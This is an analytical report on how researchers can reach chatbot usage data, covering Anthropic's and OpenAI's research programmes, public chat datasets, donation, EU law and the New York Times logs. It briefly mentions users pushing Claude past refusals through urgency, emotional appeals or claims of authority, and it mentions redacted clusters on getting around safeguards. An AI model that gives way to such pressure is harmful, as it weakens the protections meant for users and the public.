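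For the main studies, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each research group. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai chats. METR received results from Claude Code sessions before and after a model release, so that it could compare the two models. All the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic ran the software on its own servers and paid for the runs, and no outside researcher saw a transcript.

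The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the content, and the groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.

Accuracy is potentially the broadest of these grounds, since a company can call almost any unwelcome claim inaccurate. Anthropic reports that it asked only for corrections to how the write-ups described its software, which would be a sparing use of this power.

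### What Anthropic removed

After a manual check of every cluster, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. The table, which covers only open-ended facets, gives the proportion of results that staff redacted or removed.

| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

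The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic removed entirely because it considered the prompt suspect. Anthropic may well have been right, but it did not name the facet in its appendix. The public dataset contains only what the partners received, so outsiders cannot check the missing descriptions. Publishing the prompt's wording would help them judge the decision without exposing any user.

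Anthropic shared most of the clusters in which people broke its rules. It redacted those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The redactions can be defended on the grounds that a list of working methods would help other people to use them. But such a list is also evidence of how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic has an interest in making them look effective.

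Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the Stanford group, give a different account of the removals in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They write that Anthropic removed some conversations, fewer than 5%, because they did not comply with its usage policies. If that were right, their statistics would describe only people who follow those policies.

The published data fit Anthropic's account better. The group's main facets cover 249,834 conversations, whereas removing 4.28% from a sample of 250,000 would have left about 239,000. One published cluster also describes users who try to push Claude past a refusal with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. The multiple-choice results therefore probably still include rule-breakers, and only some written descriptions are missing.

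### What the Stanford group found

Shao and colleagues had Claude rate how much was at stake in each conversation. "Ephemeral" tasks are private and easy to undo, while "operational" ones have moderate stakes, usually within a team. "Consequential" tasks affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could be costly. "High-stakes" tasks are irreversible or could have major public, financial or legal effects. There was no task to rate in 34% of conversations. Of the rest, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes.

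The top two categories add up to 56%, which Anthropic mistakenly reported as "over half of Claude conversations". The percentage leaves out conversations without a task, and the share of all conversations is about 37%. The paper's count of conversations that went on to a question about high-stakes tasks supports this reading. That count is 19,447, or 7.8% of the whole sample, which is close to 12% of the two thirds of conversations that had a task. Even 37% is a lot of consequential work, but Anthropic's summary overstated the share by about half.

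Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%, and coursework had the smallest. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones.

The group's most useful result for the debate about automation comes from a five-point scale of human control. The human led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. That share was higher for making slides (58.7%) and lower for personal medical guidance (4.9%).

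Anthropic had labeled 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation in November 2025. Changes in use over the following months could explain some of the gap between this and Stanford's figure, but most of it is probably due to different definitions. A user whose conversation Anthropic labels as automation could still count as leading on Stanford's scale. A legislator who asks how often people leave the work to Claude could be told "nearly half" or "less than a fifth", depending on who wrote the question. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders write their own questions, although in this case their figure is more favorable to Anthropic.

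Shao and colleagues also examined what people did with Claude's output. Reworking it was the most common response at every level of stakes. The share who used it unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. However, reworking also fell, from 60% for consequential tasks to 52% for high-stakes ones, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. The researchers interpret this shift in their results as a sign that users scrutinise the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion as a possible weakening of human oversight. Somebody would have to read the conversations to find out which interpretation is right.

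About half of conversations (49.7%) contained "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down, including vague requests and misunderstandings. The source was Claude in 38.6% of these cases, the user in 19.4%, and both in 42%. Claude was therefore at least partly responsible for friction in about 40% of all conversations. In its summary, Anthropic emphasised that friction is often productive and left out this breakdown.

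Some evidence supports the more optimistic reading. Users took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, and when they challenged Claude's reasoning, the outcome was rated productive 81.5% of the time. But Claude was also used to classify these outcomes, which may have inflated the second figure because Claude had taken part in the arguments.

The paper's policy argument is weaker. Across 19 countries, higher scores for government readiness for AI correlated with users asking Claude for explanations more often (0.54) and using its output directly less often (−0.46). Shao and colleagues suggest that AI may widen inequality between countries and ask whether policy should target the readiness gap. But 19 countries is a small sample, and Claude users in poorer countries may differ from those in richer ones in their jobs, education and reasons for using it.

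Two of the pilot's restrictions limit what these findings can support. The group had no transcripts, so it could not check its labels on Claude's traffic. It instead tested each facet on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's labels matched the researchers' 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the prompts until the labels matched every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations, because the test used only ten chats per facet and the researchers had used those chats to improve the prompts. The paper also draws conclusions about "workers" and "the workforce", although its sample includes students and patients and excludes everyone using Claude through an employer's contract. Anthropic chose that exclusion, but the group could have worded its conclusions more carefully.

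### The unfinished studies

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. The delay is not evidence that Anthropic is holding anything back, because the 60-day deadline was for a first draft and academic papers often take longer. But the main public account of both studies comes from Anthropic, whose product they examine.

According to Anthropic, the Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. States such as absorption and frustration also went together much as they do when people browse the web. These are correlations, so Claude may cheer people up, or it may respond warmly to people who are already cheerful.

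METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones. The study extends the method in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which treats such estimates as a soft upper bound on the time actually saved. Anthropic's summary calls the results preliminary but leaves out the caveat about the upper bound. It would be safer to wait for METR's own version before quoting the finding.

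METR's proposal resembled a study Anthropic was already doing, which it published in June 2026 as *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and thinks this improved both teams' work. A second team working on similar data is valuable because it might reach a different conclusion, but that becomes a little less likely if the two teams discuss their methods first.

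### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI announced its programme on 8 June 2026 with a public call for proposals. OpenAI (2026) offered each project a grant of $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a six-month project would receive $70,000 and a one-year project $115,000. Researchers get approved product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but they do not get conversation data "under any circumstances".

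Unlike Anthropic's partners, researchers in OpenAI's Exchange or their assistants have to do the analysis themselves. OpenAI asks applicants how detailed the data needs to be and whether they would link it to outside data, and it gives priority to those who have unique data of their own. Researchers who linked ChatGPT use to employment records could test whether employers respond to AI, which they could not do with Anthropic's clusters. The Exchange could therefore produce better evidence about jobs than Anthropic's pilot.

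The researchers design and analyse the study independently, but they have to share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through a company review. OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last of these is worryingly vague, because a request for context could mean adding the sample dates to a chart or adding several paragraphs on productivity around a finding about job losses.

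The call for proposals does not cover what happens if OpenAI and a researcher disagree. It requires a written output, but a memo is enough, so researchers do not have to publish a paper. OpenAI described all these terms as preliminary, so the signed agreements may differ.

OpenAI's ten priority topics for the Exchange include some that could produce awkward answers, such as who is not benefiting from AI and whether businesses are becoming dependent on AI platforms. None covers how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice or how many of its users are in crisis. These omissions are unsurprising because economists run the programme, but they make the Exchange unlikely to improve on OpenAI's own estimates of mental distress.

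OpenAI chose 14 of the more than 460 teams that applied to its international research program, or about 3%, according to *Onderzoeksgroep van VUB geselecteerd voor internationaal onderzoeksprogramma van OpenAI*, a press release from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) (Vandevelde, 2026). Researchers at American universities lead 11 of the projects. Andres Algaba leads the Brussels project, "The Rate and Direction of Automated Science", which examines which research questions scientists will take up faster as AI automates more of their work, and which they may neglect. VUB expects the results to appear in scientific publications.

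The selected researchers include Anders Humlum, who co-authored the Danish study that found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and Algaba, whose group has shown that language models reproduce and exaggerate human citation habits. OpenAI does not seem to have chosen only researchers friendly to it. Its page on the group lists no results so far. The shortest projects could have finished by now, but most had to complete contracts and data approvals after the selection in the summer, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of results.

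### The two programmes compared

| | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Three groups that Anthropic already knew | 14 projects from more than 460 applications |
| Questions | Partners wrote them, with technical help and legal checks from Anthropic | Researchers propose them, and OpenAI favours its priority topics |
| Data | Clusters and tallies from consumer plans | Approved usage data, but no conversation data |
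| Analysis | Anthropic runs the software and partners interpret the results | Researchers or their assistants do it |
| Money | Anthropic paid for the runs | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month |
| Confidentiality | Anthropic has put the partners' data online | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Grounds for review | Privacy, misuse, confidential information, accuracy | Accuracy, privacy, legal compliance, "appropriate context" |
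| Publication | Partners may publish inconvenient findings | Researchers coordinate with OpenAI |
| Results by early December 2026 | One full paper | None listed |

Anthropic's terms on publication are clearly better. Because the data is public, anyone can also recalculate the Stanford group's figures or analyse the Oxford results without waiting for Oxford. A non-disclosure agreement makes such checks difficult.

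A third company, Google, funds economists but does not list usage data among the benefits, so they will need to find their data elsewhere. According to Google's *AI and economy researchers*, each member of the first group receives $100,000 in unrestricted funding, as well as computing resources and early access to new models. Google chooses who gets the money, but it has less control over any particular study because the funding is unrestricted.

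### Conflicts of interest

AI companies gain from some findings and lose from others. A large estimate of time saved helps them sell subscriptions. Evidence that AI assists workers without replacing them weakens the case for regulation, and evidence that chatbots are safe helps the companies in court. These interests sometimes conflict, since a finding that AI can do entire jobs may please investors but alarm legislators.

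Academic partners have interests too. The Stanford group had a seed grant from the university, so it did not depend on Anthropic for research funds, but it did depend on the company for data and would presumably like more. OpenAI pays its outside researchers directly, and three professors work part-time on its economics team as "economists in residence". Readers should know about these ties, particularly if the academics go on to advise governments, although the ties do not make the results wrong.

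In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, partly because the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm.

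Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns in an internal message, arguing that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team's rigorous analysis helps people understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause.

The account relies heavily on anonymous sources, and Cunningham declined to comment. Nothing in it suggests that the published ChatGPT figures are false. But OpenAI may have left other studies unfinished or unreleased, and readers can't tell that from the published figures. Kwon's argument doesn't fully answer this concern, because a company can publish evidence of a problem while it is still working on solutions.

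The review process in the Exchange also matters because, if staff economists found it hard to publish unwelcome results, outside researchers who need OpenAI's approval for data could face the same difficulty. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by publishing its standard agreement and letting researchers disclose any changes it asked them to make.

### The companies' reasons for keeping control

Privacy is the best reason for withholding transcripts. Earlier experiments showed that AI agents can identify people from conversations that contain no names, and no university could promise that hundreds of thousands of private chats would never leak. Privacy also justifies checking results before they leave the company, but it is a much weaker reason to review conclusions. Once Anthropic had checked the clusters and handed them over, Stanford's writing about them could hardly expose anyone further.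 OpenAI has a better case for a final privacy check, because its researchers work with more detailed data and could accidentally publish a table that reveals private information.

Outsiders find trade secret claims harder to assess because they can't see what the company is protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the pilot, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

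Competition is a believable reason for a company to hide how it builds its models, but it would be a far less convincing reason to hide the share of users who ask about chest pain. The case for hiding total traffic and detailed figures on business customers is somewhere in between, since competitors could use them to win customers.

METR also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they have to take some of the argument on trust. Outside researchers who study usage data should have the same right, and using it would not reveal the companies' secrets.

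Cost is an obstacle to outside studies, though computing is only a small part of it. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, a run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $122. Even if each of the Stanford study's 17 facets cost as much as a whole run, the total would be about $2,100. Most of the expense must be staff time for helping with questions, legal review and reading every cluster. A fee or a public grant could pay for that time, so cost is a better argument for limiting the number of studies than for letting the company choose them. Anthropic has not yet decided how far to expand the programme.

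The companies can also point to bad news they have published as evidence that they don't release only flattering results. OpenAI released its estimates of users in mental distress. Anthropic ran a randomised trial on whether AI help harms software developers' skills, and found that those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz about the work they had just done, compared with 67% for those who did not. Anthropic also published clusters about misuse of Claude.

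Examples of companies publishing unwelcome results don't show how many such results went unpublished. Suppose a company's data supports 20 studies, ten with welcome results and ten with unwelcome ones. If the company releases all ten welcome studies and four of the unwelcome ones, it can cite those four as proof of its honesty. Yet 71% of the published studies would have welcome results, compared with half of all 20, even if every study were accurate.

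The remedy is to announce studies before anyone knows the results, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. Anthropic partly did this by naming the Oxford and METR projects and releasing their data before the papers were ready. If either group never publishes, outsiders can ask why and analyse the data themselves. OpenAI has named the researchers in its 14 projects, so outsiders can check which of them publish, but can't see the results of those who don't.

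## Ways to obtain conversations without the company's permission

Researchers who want to avoid the companies' programmes can use public collections of chats, ask people to donate their own, or invoke European law. Courts can also order a company to hand over logs. So far, only public collections and donations have given researchers conversations they can read and quote. Both come from people who were willing to share, so they are better for studying what happens in a conversation than for estimating how often it happens.

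### Public datasets

WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could try 25 models. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that users had already made public. They searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the format that chatbots use for shared conversations, then opened each page with an automated browser and saved the text.

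| Dataset | Conversations | Period | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | ChatGPT |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | 25 models |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |

ShareChat is the smallest of these datasets, but its conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the chatbots' replies are about five times as long. Many visitors to the LMSYS site were probably trying out a model, not using it to get something done. ShareChat has very little data on some products, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT but only 946 from Claude.

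None of these collections is a random sample of ordinary use. WildChat has a larger share of programming than Microsoft's Bing Copilot had. ShareChat's topics also differ greatly from those in OpenAI's own figures. When Yan and colleagues sorted its messages into OpenAI's seven broad topics, practical guidance made up 8.4% of requests and writing 10.1%, whereas OpenAI's figures for personal ChatGPT plans are 28.1% and 21%.

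Some of that gap may come from the labels. A small open model labeled 19% of messages "Other/Unknown", but even if all of those were requests for practical guidance, that category's share would still be slightly below OpenAI's figure. Some of the gap may also come from ShareChat's inclusion of Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine. But people also choose which conversations to publish, and a surprising answer about history is more appealing to share than advice about a rash.

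The same habit probably affects how much abuse and sexual content the datasets contain. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues call ShareChat substantially less toxic than earlier datasets, but while its rate is less than half of WildChat's, it is only slightly below LMSYS-Chat-1M's. None of these figures measures how common such messages are in private use.

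Public datasets are more useful for studying chatbots' replies, which company statistics mostly leave out. In ShareChat, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, cited X 40,624 times, more than three times as often as it cited Wikipedia. Anyone worried about where chatbots get their news can check this in the text. Outsiders can also check a model's labels against the conversations. Yan and colleagues had a model list what each user wanted and judge whether the chatbot delivered it, then reviewed 100 conversations by hand. The model identified 85.1% of the users' intentions correctly and, for 92.5% of those, correctly judged whether the chatbot had delivered, so it got both right about 79% of the time. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot could not run this kind of check on Claude's traffic.

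Consent is a weak point of ShareChat. Yan and colleagues reasonably argue that people who decide to share a conversation only after it ends behave more naturally than people who know researchers are watching. But someone who creates a link to show a colleague has not agreed to be in a dataset. Tran, Lu and colleagues note in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* that in August 2025 people discovered Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some with passport numbers and medical records. ShareGPT, an earlier collection of shared chats, is no longer publicly available because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

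ShareChat used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. It lists ten languages that the software handles, but the dataset covers 101. Even where the software works, AI agents can sometimes identify people from what remains.

Public datasets also age quickly. The Center for Humane Technology complains that much of WildChat comes from conversations with obsolete models. Finding dangerous medical advice in a chat from 2023 would show very little about what ChatGPT says today. The Center also complains that nobody can be sure why people contributed their conversations.

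### Donated histories

Users of the main chatbots can download their own history and give it to a researcher. The great advantage of donation is that it links the conversations to a real person, whom the researcher can question. METR, for example, could question the staff whose Claude Code transcripts it studied. Another study collected ChatGPT histories from 408 people who take part in online surveys, and found that they rarely used AI to help with their answers.

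These samples are tiny by the companies' standards, but the bigger problem is the people who refuse. If a fraction *r* of the people invited donate their chats, and a fraction *m* of the donors have some characteristic, then the share among everyone invited lies somewhere between:

rm and rm + (1 − r)

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, 200 donate, and 60 of the donors have asked a chatbot about their mental health. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 might have done so too, so the true share of the 1,000 could be anything from 6% to 86%. With 800 donors and the same 30% rate, the range would shrink to between 24% and 44%. Readers can't calculate this range unless a donation study reports how many people it invited as well as how many donated.

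Researchers can narrow the range by comparing donors with refusers on questions that both groups answered, as in the study with 408 donors. But people who refuse because their chats are embarrassing would look like donors in that comparison.

Some users will probably refuse to share their conversations. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances. The researchers also showed each person 30 imaginary cases in which somebody shared their chats, varying details such as the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards.

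Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing personal details all made sharing more acceptable. The recipient made no detectable difference, even between a university researcher and a big technology company. Academics who assume that people will trust them may therefore be wrong. However, opinions about imaginary cases may not predict what people do, and WildChat collected a million conversations by offering something people wanted.

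Donors can also delete conversations before exporting the rest. Suppose 10 of every 100 conversations concern something sensitive. If donors delete half of the sensitive ones and a tenth of the others, 5 sensitive and 81 other conversations remain. The sensitive share drops from 10% to 5.8%, even if everybody agrees to donate.

### Browser extensions and panels

A browser extension that copies each chatbot page as the user visits it could record conversations before anyone deletes them. But according to *Beyond Red Teaming*, a late 2023 proposal from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, such tools take a lot of time and money to build, fewer people participate when asked to install one, and activity on phones, particularly iPhones, is nearly impossible to capture.

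An extension that records only desktop use would probably exaggerate how much people use chatbots for their jobs, because work was never among the leading uses of consumer Copilot on phones. The error could be large. Exported histories avoid this problem because they normally include conversations from every device on the account. They also predate the researcher's request, so people could not have changed their behaviour because a researcher was watching.

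Extensions can also bring legal trouble. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics notes that Facebook threatened legal action against NYU researchers over a tool that consenting volunteers had installed.

Commercial panels pay people to let a company track their browsing. The Pew Research Center used one to study 900 American adults in March 2025 and found they clicked on a search result in 8% of Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. A panel includes people who never open a chatbot, so it can show how common chatbot use is. It usually records which pages people visit and for how long, but not the text of their chats, so it is more useful for checking chatbot companies' user numbers than their topic labels.

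### Other people in the chat

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics argues that donating chatbot data avoids a consent problem with donating social media data. People who donate their feeds also hand over posts by others who never agreed to take part. A chat has no other participants, and OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of both their messages and the replies.

Owning the text of a chat settles the user's rights with respect to OpenAI, but it does not give the user permission to share other people's private information, such as a boss's emails, a partner's drinking or a child's test results. Researchers could reduce the harm by running software on the donor's own computer that extracts only what the study needs, such as the topic and length of each chat, but they would lose much of the detail that makes donated chats useful.

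### Making donation easier

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics wanted AI companies to build data donation into their products. Its researchers had learned from a decade of work on social media that easier donation methods produce better samples. For example, more people will give a researcher their Twitter handle than will download their YouTube history. The center also argued that donation would benefit the companies, because data on real use would show how common failures are, whereas if outsiders can only look for failures, most news about chatbots will be about failures.

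This argument is three years old, and the companies have mostly chosen to publish their own statistics instead. A donation button would also give them some of the control that donation is supposed to avoid, since they could redesign or remove it.

The Center for Humane Technology proposes independent repositories to which users could send their chats. It points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from any country use the data. With a similar archive of chats, researchers could follow the same person across many conversations and link those conversations to survey answers about loneliness or health. They would need this to study a case like Adam Raine's, in which the trouble developed over months.

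Even a large chat archive would be skewed by refusals. UK Biobank recruited only about one in twenty of the people it invited, and those who joined were healthier than the general population. It has still been very useful for research on the causes of disease, but epidemiologists avoid using it to estimate how many British people are ill. A chat archive would have the same strengths and weaknesses, and it would probably contain few conversations from children, since their parents would have to agree.

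The center's other model is Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system for monitoring the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers keep their records, and researchers send in queries and get back only the answers. The center would like AI companies to build a shared version, so that researchers could run the same query on several chatbots' logs. That would be far better for estimating how common something is, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

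### The right to take data elsewhere

European privacy law lets people donate their data without the company's permission. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and give it to anyone. The company normally has a month to respond and cannot charge a fee. Users can also ask the company to send the data directly to someone else, such as a university, but only "where technically feasible". In principle, this is the donation button that the NYU researchers wanted, though a company can dispute whether a direct transfer is feasible.

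The right covers what a user has "provided". This clearly includes the user's messages but may not include the chatbot's replies, and European regulators have said it excludes what a company infers about someone. The separate right of access in Article 15 is broader and should cover inferences such as an estimated age. Neither right lets researchers request anyone else's data, so they still have to recruit participants one at a time.

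ChatGPT users in the EU may later gain a stronger right to share their conversations. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, to give any third party a user authorises continuous, real-time access to that user's data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is no longer far-fetched that OpenAI could become a gatekeeper. If it did, volunteers could authorise a study once and let researchers collect their chats for months, on phones as well as computers.

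### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Portability depends on each user's help, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) can require a company to give data to researchers directly. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply.

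*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains two legal routes. Researchers can ask the company for data that is already publicly accessible. For anything else, they need a national regulator to vet them and then request the data on their behalf.

The public route is useful for studying social media posts, but it will reveal little about chats, most of which are private. The other route could reveal much more, but only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors, elections and mental well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT encourages disordered eating would easily qualify. Article 40 is unlikely to improve the evidence on jobs, because a study of time saved at work probably would not qualify.

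It is also uncertain which conversations the law covers. The 159.1 million EU users that OpenAI reports are users of ChatGPT's search function, and many chats don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not seem to separate search from chat, and that Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging. They suggest that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, researchers might get data on searches, such as those for election dates, but not on chats in which people confide in ChatGPT.

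Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk on 16 September 2026 that no one had yet obtained private data from any platform by this route (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch announced only that it was requesting the data, which is consistent with Weller's account.

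Researchers have had more success getting public data, though this depends heavily on the company. Bruns reports elsewhere that, in a tracker based on researchers' own reports, X had rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters.

One rejected application shows how demanding the private route is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data.

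The team had not even proved that its members were eligible, although they worked full-time at two Dutch universities. They had applied in the Netherlands, but the Irish regulator was responsible for the decision because TikTok has its European base in Ireland, and their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. Two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

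OpenAI's European company is also in Ireland, so requests for ChatGPT data would presumably go to the same regulator. At the pace of the TikTok case, an application filed in early January 2027 would get an answer around the end of April. Even after approval, the company can ask for changes, enter mediation or appeal, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

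OpenAI might also offer less than the conversations themselves. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data" and that platforms interpret it narrowly as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Under that interpretation, another set of tables like Signals would be enough.

According to Weller, the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial, so applicants have to guess what data a company holds. For ChatGPT, one good guess is the unpublished error rates behind OpenAI's estimates of mental distress, along with the results of any human checks. A vetted researcher could sensibly request these first, because mental well-being is among the risks the law names and error rates don't reveal anyone's conversations.

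### The New York Times case

Courts have forced OpenAI to hand over far more conversations than any researcher has obtained. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted its logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million after negotiations, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

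| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise delete |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders it to produce 20 million de-identified conversations |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds her orders |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs |

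OpenAI objected to the first order, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers were only speculating about what the deleted ones contained (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Under the order, the company had to keep chats for the lawsuit even if users had deleted them for privacy.

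The dispute over the 20 million conversations was mainly about relevance. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copy news articles, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that might. OpenAI proposed to search for those and hand over only the results, but Wang rejected this, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The whole sample is statistically useful because a search for the newspaper's name could miss an article that ChatGPT copied without credit, and because the publishers need the other conversations to calculate how often copying happens.

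Wang thought that removing identifying details and limiting access by court order protected users well enough. OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy was still at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI could have made a stronger case by citing experiments in which AI agents identified some people from transcripts without names. But a court can punish an expert who tries to identify users, while nobody can police everyone who downloads a public dataset.

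Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, also questioned OpenAI's concern for privacy. He said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place.

Stein found only that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He did not rule that anyone with a good reason may see chat logs, and academics who are not suing OpenAI have no claim to them.

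Only vetted experts may see the random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to Particle News' *OpenAI moves to overturn order for 20 million deidentified ChatGPT logs*, a summary from a news aggregator. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business customers. It would be very valuable for research, but outsiders will be unable to recalculate the experts' estimates of copying, even if those estimates come out at a trial.

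The sample may also no longer be random. OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order. But *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the publishers had selected, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were "unusable". If the allegation about replacements is true, the sample underrepresents the conversations OpenAI deleted, and those deleted at users' request are likely to be the more sensitive ones.

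Сизов reports that the publishers also allege OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations for its own use before they sued. If so, preparing such data for outsiders may be less of a burden than the company suggested. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

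Lawsuits occasionally make conversations public. The filings in the Raine family's case quote parts of Adam's chats and, according to the Center for Humane Technology, describe ChatGPT as mentioning suicide six times as often as he did. No published usage statistic contains anything like this. However, the evidence comes from one user's history, and the family's lawyers chose what to quote. It is a reason to look for the same pattern in other people's conversations, but it can't show how common the pattern is.

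## How governments could collect usage data

Governments can ask AI companies for usage statistics, order them to report, or survey workers and employers directly. Members of the US Congress have proposed versions of all three. Several AI companies support the Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476), which would let companies choose whether to report. The act could give companies common definitions for the first time, but readers would not know which companies the data came from and would have little chance of spotting mistakes.

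### What the Workforce Transparency Act would do

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April 2026. Five of the bill's sections would shape the data.

| Section | Provision |
|---|---|
| 4 | AI providers, and organisations that use their systems under negotiated contracts, may submit aggregate statistics that are at least 91 days old. A first submission can cover the previous two years. |
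| 5 | Submissions must leave out personal data, trade secrets and anything the company has promised to protect. They are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. |
| 6 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the scheme with the Census Bureau. The Labor Department publishes a database that does not attribute data to any company, and reports to Congress every year. |
| 7 | Federal agencies may not draw an adverse inference against a company that declines. |
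| 8 | The department can seek an injunction against a knowing and willful misrepresentation. |

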